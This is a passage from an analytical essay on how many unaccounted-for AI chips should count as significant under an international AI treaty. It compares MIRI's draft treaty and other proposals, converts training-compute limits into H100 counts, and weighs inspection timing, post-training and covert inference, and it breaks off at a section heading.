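The third difference is that no physical threshold determines how much compute is dangerous. A nuclear chain reaction cannot sustain itself below the critical mass, which depends on the material and the design of the bomb. This limits the disagreement over the nuclear figure but does not settle it, as the dispute over 8 kg showed. The lowest figure that critics proposed for plutonium was an eighth of the IAEA's, whereas published limits on AI training runs differ by a factor of a thousand.

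Capability tends to rise gradually with compute, and nobody can point to an amount below which a model is certainly harmless. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They therefore choose a low limit, 10^24 FLOP. They report that several models had already exceeded it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Unlike the critical mass of plutonium, the compute needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms improve.

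Finally, a developer can copy a finished model. Each bomb requires new material, so a state with 24 kg of plutonium unaccounted for might have three bombs, and it would need another 8 kg for a fourth. With compute, almost all of the danger can come from the first success. Once a covert project has trained a model, it can run a thousand copies without further training if it has enough chips. If someone steals or publishes the model, people in other countries can have it too. Confiscating the chips afterwards does not undo any of this.

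A covert project can also start with a copy of a model that someone else has released and continue training it, which may require far less compute than training a model from scratch. A state cannot download a nearly finished nuclear weapon, so setting the significant quantity slightly too high is riskier in a compute agreement than in nuclear safeguards.

Baker lists other differences, which affect how easily inspectors can detect cheating but not how much compute is significant. Uranium centrifuges release tiny particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI has no obvious equivalent. But the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of uranium, so new chips are easier to track. Inspectors should find it easier to establish how many chips are missing than how much plutonium is, but governments will find it harder to agree on how many missing chips would be significant.

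### Figures that are easy to mistake for it

Proposals for AI agreements contain many thresholds. Most of them belong to one of three types, and none of these is a significant quantity.

A limit on the size of a training run, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, restricts what developers may do with any chips, whether declared and inspected or hidden. The limit can supply the activity in the definition of a significant quantity, but converting it into a number of chips also requires specifying the time available.

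A declaration size is the size above which the owner of a cluster must report it or put it under monitoring. Scher and colleagues would set this at 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They base this figure on what a single cluster could accomplish, and it does not limit how many smaller clusters a country may contain. Two thousand clusters of 15 H100e each, totaling 30,000 H100e, would all be exempt.

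The smallest detectable facility depends on the inspectors' methods. Koopmanschap and Barten look for each method's "enforcement breaking point", the size at which it stops working. For satellites, they put it at roughly 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to hide the building. A better satellite would lower this figure, but the missing chips would be as dangerous as before. If the significant quantity is 2,000 H100e and inspectors can only find sites of 10,000, they could miss a significant quantity, and raising the threshold to 10,000 would only hide the problem. The IAEA did something similar when it adopted a looser standard for large plants based on what its measurements could achieve.

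The tolerance is a separate quantity that the parties choose, and it should be well below the significant quantity. If both were 11,600 H100e, a state could openly be short 11,000 H100e without having to explain the shortfall, and another 600 unrecorded H100e would be enough to complete the forbidden run.

### Three test cases

Whether the same missing chips count as a significant quantity can depend on which figure is used. In the cases below, the agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the declaration size is 16 H100e.

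| Missing chips | Most work they could do | Above the declaration size? | Large enough for satellites to find? | Enough for the forbidden run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e in one hall for 100 days | 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Borderline | Not quite (86%) |
| 10,000 H100e in 1,000 rooms for 100 days | 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Not quite (86%) |
| 100,000 H100e in one place for 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes (2.6 times over) |

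The single hall falls just short of a significant quantity only because inspectors find it on day 100. If they found it 16 days later, the run would be complete. An agreement that treated 10,000 missing H100e as harmless would therefore depend on inspectors always meeting their deadlines.

If 10,000 H100e were split evenly among 1,000 rooms, no room would have to be declared and none would be noticed in satellite images. The chips could do as much arithmetic as those in the hall. Slow connections between the rooms would probably reduce how much of that arithmetic a developer could use to train one model, but inspectors could not assume that the amount still usable was harmless.

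Koopmanschap and Barten treat such cases inconsistently. They write that undetected chips can violate an agreement if their combined compute exceeds the threshold, but later count detection as successful when no single facility above the threshold remains unknown. If the threshold were 5,000 H100e, the rooms would together hold twice that amount, but each would be far below it. Detection would then count as successful under the second criterion even if inspectors had found none of the chips.

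The 100,000 H100e are ten times as many chips as in the hall, but they do only three times as much work because they are missing for less than a third as long. The significant quantity of 11,600 H100e assumes that chips are missing for 100 days, so comparing the 100,000 H100e with it would exaggerate the violation. For 30 days, the significant quantity is about 38,600 H100e.

This case also shows a weakness of periodic counts. If the owner completes the forbidden run in a month and then puts the chips back, an inspector who counts them at the end of the year will find every one in place with the right identifier. Plutonium differs because a state cannot return it and still have the bomb made from it. Accounting for chips therefore requires knowing where they were between counts, which would take something like the IAEA's seals and cameras or a record of what the chips were doing.

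### What published proposals specify

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find numerical thresholds in four. One is MIRI's draft. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table gives the thresholds from their comparison and converts speeds into H100e at 16-bit precision.

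| Proposal | Threshold | In H100e | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10^25 FLOP | – | Limit on a training run |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring above 10^22 | – | Limit on a training run |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | – | Limit on post-training |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 16 H100e | 16 | Declaration size |
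| Miotti and colleagues | Ban above 10^27 FLOP, licence above 10^25 | – | Limit on a training run |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | Closest to a declaration size |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s | about 10,000 | Cap on speed |
| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27 FLOP, licence above 10^25 | – | Limit on a training run |
| Aguirre | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | Closest to a declaration size |
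| Aguirre | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s | about 100,000 | Cap on speed |

The conversions from FLOP/s are approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify the numerical precision of the speeds, and at 8-bit precision each speed would correspond to half as many H100e. Their table also leaves open whether a speed limit applies to a cluster, a site or a running model. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, regardless of how much compute the changes use.

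None of the thresholds in the table is a significant quantity or a tolerance. The caps on speed restrict what an owner may operate openly. Although 10,000 H100e is a plausible number of chips to worry about, a cap at that level does not imply that 9,000 hidden H100e would be acceptable.

The proposals contain some of what is needed to define a significant quantity, since each names at least one prohibited activity. If 100 days are available for a banned training run, the limits on training correspond to about 116 H100e for MIRI's draft, 1,160 for Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 116,000 for both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre. MIRI's limit on post-training corresponds to 12. Most of this 10,000-fold disagreement is about which activities are dangerous, and more accurate counting would not resolve it.

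If a proposal limits both FLOP and FLOP/s, dividing the first limit by the second gives the time needed to reach the FLOP limit at the maximum speed. An installation running constantly at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed would reach their training limit in about three years, and their licensing thresholds give the same period. Both pairs of limits in Aguirre's proposal give about four months. Under MIRI's draft, 16 H100e would take about two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. These periods are the closest the proposals come to giving a time available, although the speed limits may have had other purposes.

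Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. They expect a real agreement to leave such details out of the main text, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when it left inspection rules to separate agreements between the IAEA and each state. A technical body could then revise the significant quantity as algorithms improve, without reopening the treaty. But the IAEA has also been free to revise its significant quantity for plutonium this way, and its member states have kept it at 8 kg since at least 1987.

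## From the size of a training run to a number of chips

Most proposals ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP, but inspectors who find a gap in a country's records only know how many chips are missing. To judge whether the gap matters, they have to work out how many chips a cheat would need to complete a banned run before anyone stopped it.

### The formula

The figure of 11,600 H100e for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days came from a single division. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring AI chips, uses the same division to find the smallest number of chips that could complete a given run:

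chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (usable speed per chip × time available)

Shavit calculates that ten H100s could train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, in about a year.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes 6 FLOP per weight for each token of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 80 billion weights on 2.1 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 80 billion × 2.1 trillion FLOP, or about 10^24.

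The formula assumes that every chip works throughout the training run and that adding chips never slows the others down. A real project would therefore need more chips than the formula gives, but a significant quantity is meant to be a minimum.

### How fast the chips would run

A chip's usable speed depends on precision and utilisation. The table shows how many H100e a run of 10^25 FLOP would need over one year under different assumptions.

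| Precision | Utilisation | Usable speed per H100e | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 50% | 10 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 317 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 641 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 916 |
| 16-bit | 15% | 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 2,140 |

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes the range in the last two rows for most training at two Chinese companies. Those companies used H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections. Scher and colleagues use the values in the top row for their draft treaty and call them "realistic but optimistic". Shavit gets the same speed by assuming 16-bit arithmetic at full utilisation, which no real project achieves.

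An inspectorate should assume that a cheat is efficient. If it based its figure on the bottom row and the cheat achieved the efficiency in the top row, the figure would be almost seven times too high. Even the top row may become too slow, because some newer chips handle 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as 8-bit ones. A developer who learned to train in 4-bit could need only about half as many H100e.

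Precision also affects how the parties count FLOP. If two 8-bit operations counted as one 16-bit operation, a developer could switch to 8-bit arithmetic and perform twice as many operations within the same limit. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting each 8-bit operation in full.

The formula leaves out memory, which can also raise the number of chips needed. During training, the chips have to store the model's weights and the numbers used to update them, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per weight. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 16 of them can hold a model with about 80 billion weights, just enough for the 10^24 FLOP example above. A model with a trillion weights would need about 200 H100s, however long its developer was willing to wait.

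A cheat could get around this limit by keeping some of the numbers in cheaper, slower memory outside the chips, or by training a smaller model on more data with the same number of FLOP. The parties should therefore not tolerate more missing chips just because the chips have little memory.

MIRI has added memory to its own limit for a different reason. It worried that a cheat could train one model across many small clusters, each slow enough to stay undeclared. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that owners would also have to declare any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total in 16 H100s. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of training a model this way.

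### Runs of different sizes

The next table applies the formula using 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, comes from Scher and colleagues. The others come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Training run (FLOP) | Model of about this size | H100e for 90 days | H100e for one year | H100e for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | – | 129 | 32 | 16 |
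| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 386 | 95 | 48 |
| 10^25 | Inflection-2 | 1,290 | 317 | 159 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 2,700 | 666 | 333 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 64,300 | 15,900 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 | None known | 129,000 | 31,700 | 15,900 |

Any error in the estimated FLOP changes the number of chips by the same factor. The figure for Inflection-2 is fairly reliable because its developer published it. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used the formula in reverse, multiplying the chips OpenAI is thought to have used by their speed and the length of the run. For some other models, it can estimate FLOP only from test scores. When it checked this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

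In July 2026, xAI's Grok 4 still had the largest known training run listed on Epoch AI's website. Developers have probably done larger ones without publishing details, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 320,000 H100e running for 90 days.

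### Why MIRI chose 16

Scher and colleagues justify their declaration size of 16 H100e partly with the formula. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which a developer needs approval, about ten weeks to reach 10^23, the separate limit on post-training, and two years to reach the banned 10^24. An owner could therefore easily do an unapproved run of 10^22 FLOP, but would find a run of 10^24 impractical.

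The limit was also meant to leave hobbyists alone. Very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and nobody would accidentally exceed the limit by keeping a few old games consoles at home.

A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. They acknowledge that a limit of 16 would be a challenge to enforce, and chose it partly because lower limits would be even less feasible.

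Finally, they think anything people can train on 16 H100s in a realistic amount of time probably poses minimal risk, as long as the agreement also bans research into better algorithms. They leave open whether the limit should fall to 8. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe.

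These reasons support a small number, but none of them favours a limit of 16 H100s over, say, 12 or 25. Concern about dangerous training is a reason to set the limit lower, while hobbyists and the difficulty of finding small clusters are reasons to set it higher. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, but adds that a run of 730 days would be longer than any so far and "might be detected". MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, which would hardly deter a government. If inspectors cannot find the cluster, the main protection is that few people would want to wait two years for a run to finish.

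### The case for 64

An online commenter objected that the proposal's limit of 16 H100s was too low. The largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the commenter calculated that 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to do that much computation, far longer than a ban was likely to last. The commenter argued that an agreement could safely allow smaller runs, since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe.

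The reader suggested a limit at which a hidden cluster would need about 50 years to produce a model as capable as the current frontier. In case algorithms improved, he or she assumed that a tenth of the FLOP would be enough. At 16-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and 50 years is about 1.58 × 10^9 seconds:

(5 × 10^26 ÷ 10) ÷ (0.5 × 10^15 × 1.58 × 10^9) ≈ 63

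The reader rounded this to 64. MIRI replied that the difference between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP largely explained why the two sides reached different limits. It also recommended assuming 8-bit precision, which would reduce the reader's figure to 32.

MIRI's explanation is incomplete, because the two calculations also differ in how long a cheat may take. The reader's training run is 500 times as large as MIRI's and the assumed chips are half as fast, which together would multiply the limit by 1,000. But the reader also allows 25 times as long and assumes that algorithms become ten times as efficient, which together divide it by 250. The reader's limit is therefore four times MIRI's, 64 rather than 16.

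If MIRI had kept its limit of 10^24 FLOP but used the reader's 50 years, the formula would have given 0.6 H100e. MIRI wants the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades. Over 20 years, two H100s would be enough to exceed the limit. A ban on undeclared clusters above 16 H100e can therefore slow a forbidden run, but it cannot guarantee that nobody completes one while the agreement lasts.

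MIRI and the reader agree that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the sense that matters here, but disagree about how far below the frontier an agreement should set its limit. MIRI compares the decision to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that it is right to brake hard. It expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. It also notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

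The reader's safety margin is thin for such a long period. Another commenter pointed out that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the previous 50 years. At the rate MIRI cites, a threefold improvement a year, a tenfold margin would last about two years, although a ban on research might make it last much longer. The absence of a catastrophe from earlier runs is also little evidence of what someone could do with 50 years to improve the resulting model. MIRI's limit is safer, but because its FLOP threshold is low, not because of the time it allows.

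### How long a cheat would wait

Developers have an economic reason to avoid training runs that last years. Better chips and algorithms keep appearing, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are usually not worthwhile.

Epoch AI derives the estimate from the rate of progress, assuming that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing speed. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can train for longer by starting earlier, but must then use older algorithms and hardware for the whole run. The best length for the run is 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) years, or about 8.6 months. Because both rates are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

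This reasoning does not apply well to a covert project, because a cheat who already has all the chips he can safely hide gains no speed by waiting for better ones. Progress in algorithms is then the only reason to wait, and the best length for a training run becomes 1 ÷ ln(3) years, or about 11 months. If an agreement also slowed algorithmic progress to 20 per cent a year, the best length would be 1 ÷ ln(1.2) years, or about five and a half years. Slowing research therefore reduces what a cheat loses by running a few chips for a long time.

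The parties should therefore base the time available to a covert project on how quickly inspectors can find and stop it. Halving this time doubles the significant quantity, along with any tolerance set as a fixed share of it. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the significant quantity is 643 H100e if the project has 180 days, 1,290 if it has 90 and 2,570 if it has 45.

The time available to a cheat is longer than the interval between counts. If chips disappear just after a count, inspectors will notice at the next one at the earliest, and then they still have to find the chips and shut them down. If they count every 90 days and need another 30 to stop the project, the cheat has 120 days, and the significant quantity for 10^25 FLOP is about 965 H100e. Counting twice as often would cut the time to 75 days and raise the quantity to about 1,540, an increase of only 60 per cent, because stopping the project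 would still take 30 days.

A count can also miss a shortfall. If each count has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it, independently of the others, inspectors need five counts to be at least 95 per cent sure of noticing. With a count every 90 days and 30 days to respond, the cheat could have 480 days, long enough to complete the training run with 241 H100e. An agreement that ignored the chance of a missed shortfall would set the figure at four times that number.

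The start of an agreement is another weak point. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to locate their clusters and bring them into declared facilities. A set of 97 H100e could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in that period, before the first register was due. Countries would then have to update their registers at least every 90 days.

If the parties want to stop a run before it is complete, they have to use a lower figure, and Shavit suggests aiming inspections at a fraction of the FLOP limit. To intervene at the halfway point, for example, the parties would divide half the training FLOP by the speed and time, which halves the number of chips they could tolerate.

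### What random inspections can catch

Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips that a country or company is known to own. At random moments, each chip would save a snapshot of the model it was training, and its owner would have to explain which training run had produced the snapshot. A single snapshot could expose an illegal run, so inspectors would need to examine only one chip that had saved a snapshot of that run.

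The number of chips inspectors have to examine depends on the size of the run, the number of chips the owner has and the deadline for detection. In one of Shavit's examples, the owner has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. By Shavit's formula, a deadline of ten days would require about 50 per cent more inspections, because fewer of the chips would have saved a snapshot by then.

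Using fewer chips for longer does little to help a cheat avoid detection. Suppose inspectors sample 229 of the 100,000 chips each month, and every chip used in the training run contains a snapshot. If the cheat uses 1,000 chips for one month, the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching him. If he uses 100 chips for ten months, they have only about a 20 per cent chance in any one month, but still a 90 per cent chance over the ten months. Shavit finds that even stretching a run a hundredfold reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

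Like the random checks that Baker proposes, this sampling covers only chips that are on a list. If someone bought 100 unlisted chips, ten months of inspections would be no more likely to find them than one month. For unrecorded chips, using fewer for longer does help a violator, because a small cluster is easier to hide.

Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. If 10,000 H100e were untraceable, their owners could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and inspectors could not rule out a secret training run of that size even after checking every chip on their lists.

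### Experiments and failed runs

The formula covers only the final training run, the one that produces the finished model. Before that, developers use a lot of compute to test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on compute for research and development (R&D) at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figures are for 2024. The others are based on documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public in January 2026.

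| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain. About 40 per cent of its estimated spending on final runs went to a single video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without its video models, the company's share would be about 12 per cent, close to the other two. Epoch AI still referred to the OpenAI estimate in September 2026, when it introduced new data on which companies use AI chips.

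Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. But spending is more useful to an inspectorate. Developers mostly pay for chips by the hour, whether or not the chips are in use, so spending indicates roughly how many chips a project occupies and for how long.

If a covert project divided its compute as these companies did, it would need 4 to 10 times as many chips as the formula gives. To train a model of Grok 4's size within a year, it would need about 70,000 to 165,000 H100e instead of 15,900. If it had 15,900 H100e and divided its time as OpenAI did, it could spend only about five weeks of the year on the final run, which would reach about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

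It would be risky to raise the significant quantity by the same factor. The companies' R&D budgets paid for several models and for research that none of those models needed. A covert project might also be able to skip many of the experiments by learning from publications, hiring people who had worked on earlier models or training on the output of existing ones. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments for such reasons. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI points out that both MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying others has not made experiments unnecessary.

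The most worrying cheat would be a developer who had trained a similar model before the agreement. It would have the code and the data, would know which methods worked, and could repeat the run with few new experiments. Some of those experiments would be legal, since MIRI's draft lets anyone do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Inspectors cannot know how much of the experimental work a cheat has already done. The parties should therefore calculate the significant quantity from the final run alone, even though most covert projects would need several times as many chips.

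## Which prohibited activity should set the figure

An inspectorate can convert any number of FLOP into a number of chips, but the parties first have to decide which prohibited activity they are worried about. The owner of missing chips could use them to train a new model, improve an existing one, run many copies of it, or test ideas for better algorithms. The compute these activities need differs by a factor of several thousand. The figures below assume that inspectors take 100 days to find and stop a covert project.

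### Training a new frontier model

Most proposals put their main limit on training from scratch, so it is the natural choice for setting the tolerance. A frontier training run can create a capability that no existing model has. It also needs more chips than the other activities, so the parties could let thousands of H100e go unaccounted for and still rule out a prohibited run. Honest countries would then cause few false alarms, and inspectors could concentrate on large collections of chips, which are the easiest to find.

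The number of chips depends heavily on which model the parties use as their example. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number.

| Model | Released | Score | Estimated training FLOP | H100e for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10^26 | 57,900 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7,600 |
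| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 670 |

The three models score within three points of one another, yet Grok 4 took an estimated 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative and the one for Kimi K2.5 likely. But even if Grok 4 took only a third of its estimate and Kimi K2.5 took three times its own, Grok 4 would still have taken almost ten times as much compute. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K2.5, released it half a year after Grok 4 and could learn from what other developers had published in the meantime, as a covert project could.

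A tolerance that ruled out only a run of Grok 4's size would therefore be far too generous. It would allow a country to have 57,000 H100e unaccounted for, enough to train about 85 models of Kimi K2.5's size at once. The parties would also struggle to keep the figure in line with the frontier. For example, Epoch AI lists no compute estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026 and scores 158 on the index.

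A more basic problem with letting training from scratch set the figure is that a cheat who obtains a strong model trained by someone else can skip the step that uses the most compute.

### Improving a model that already exists

Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model benefits from all the compute its developer used to create it.

For this reason, MIRI's draft sets a separate limit for post-training. It bans training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP and post-training with more than 10^23, and it treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many of these models are public, so Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them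 but feasible to stop people from modifying them heavily. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP for both kinds of training, someone could legally add almost another 10^24 FLOP to the 5.8 × 10^24 that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

At usable speed, 12 H100e could reach 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. The largest undeclared cluster that the draft allows could do so in ten weeks but would need two years for forbidden training from scratch, so the limit on undeclared clusters protects much less against forbidden post-training. An agreement would also have to add up successive rounds of training on the same model. Otherwise a cheat could stop just short of 10^23 FLOP, save the model and continue training it in a new round.

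How much a cheat gains from downloading an open model depends on how good those models are. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that they had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real lag may be closer to eight months if Epoch AI's index has the same flaw as the public tests examined in *How far behind are open models*, which finds that the gap is almost twice what those tests show. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made closed models commercially successful. A covert project that started from one of these would have to make up months of progress at most.

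It is less clear how much compute that would take. Much of the recent improvement in models has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, wrote that post-training generally took much less compute than the initial training. But he relied on work from 2023 and warned that growing spending on reinforcement learning could change this.

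DeepSeek's models give a rough indication of how much compute post-training can take. The company made DeepSeek-R1 by post-training DeepSeek-V3. R1's total training compute is estimated at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and V3's at about 3 × 10^24, so the additional training took around 10^24 FLOP. Because both estimates are rounded, that difference is reliable only to an order of magnitude. A covert project would need about 116 H100e to do that much training in 100 days, ten times the number that MIRI's limit implies. If it used as much compute for reinforcement learning as Moonshot used for all of Kimi K2.5, it would need 670.

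These numbers are minimums, because chips work less efficiently when a model is generating its attempts than during ordinary training. But a cheater can generate the attempts on many separate small clusters, since the chips need to exchange little data.

Memory can be a tighter constraint than speed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. Ordinary training at 16 bytes per weight would require the memory of 560 H100s. A cheat could instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of additional ones, but storing the original weights at half a byte each would still take the memory of 18 H100s. So 12 H100e could not post-train the largest open model within their own memory, but they could post-train many smaller ones.

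A tolerance set by the post-training limit would be practically impossible to enforce. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so 12 H100e is a server and a half, and a country with 2 million chips would exceed that tolerance through bookkeeping errors alone. Also, most people who post-train a model on a few servers are doing something harmless, such as teaching it an insurance company's vocabulary.

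### Running existing models at scale

Some violations would need no training. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop AI development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, limiting training is too late to prevent the danger, so an agreement has to control inference as well. The same is true of a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because its copies could develop more efficient algorithms that compensate for restrictions on hardware. MIRI's draft concentrates on training, partly because controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

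In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that just running existing models would bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement looks less secure a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though it was not fully autonomous in any area.

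Both companies measured their own products, and neither has published the models' weights. But if open models remain four to eight months behind, anyone with enough chips could run a comparable model by about spring 2027. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people could do the work of organisations of 100,000.

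Inspectors would find inference harder to police than training, even in declared data centres. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data for training than for inference, so inspectors could prevent most training by connecting chips with slow cables, but this would still allow inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring inference requires knowing about every running copy of a model. They suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre, which cannot work for weights that are already public. If a state hides chips to run an open model, the missing chips are almost the only evidence inspectors have.

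The number of chips that would matter depends on how many running copies of a model the parties want to rule out. For comparison, Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Each agent is a running copy of the model that carries out a task in many steps. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.

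Suppose a covert project wants to run 30,000 agents on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight used, so the arithmetic alone would allow 1 H100e to generate about 23,000 tokens per second:

10^15 ÷ (2 × 22 × 10^9) ≈ 23,000

Real systems are much slower, because the chips spend most of their time reading the weights and the preceding text from memory. If each H100e generates 1,000 tokens per second in total, and each agent writes 50 tokens per second, the project needs:

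30,000 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 1,500 H100e

Each H100e would then serve 20 agents at once. Both speeds are assumptions, and the next table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Tokens per second from each H100e | H100e needed if each agent writes 10 tokens per second | H100e needed if each agent writes 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 500 |

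The slower agents may be closer to reality. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, which is roughly one every 80 seconds for each of 30,000 agents. An agent that wrote 800 tokens per decision would average only 10 tokens per second, because it would spend much of its time waiting for programs to finish. Agents also read a lot of text, which the calculation leaves out. Including it would push the number of chips back up.

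Faster inspections would not change this figure much, because the agents can start work on the first day. A cheat could also split the chips into a hundred undeclared clusters of 15 H100e without slowing the agents much. Qwen3-235B would fit easily in the memory of each cluster. Kimi K3 would not fit, because even at half a byte per weight it needs about 1,400 GB, more than MIRI's draft allows in an undeclared cluster.

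Whether inference should set the tolerance depends on the training limit. In 100 days, 1,500 H100e could also perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training. If the agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the training limit implies a lower tolerance of 1,160 H100e. If it bans only runs above 10^26 FLOP, the training limit implies a tolerance of 11,600 H100e, and a country could run more than 200,000 hidden agents with that much hardware.

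The yardstick is weak because 30,000 is just the number of agents one company happened to use. Nobody has shown that 30,000 agents are dangerous and 10,000 are not, and the same chips could be doing harmless work such as customer service. A cheat might also prefer to rent declared chips and hide among the other customers, but using hidden chips would avoid the monitoring that AI companies already do. They check inference for some kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, and Anthropic passes every action its internal agents take through an automated monitor.

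### Research on a few chips

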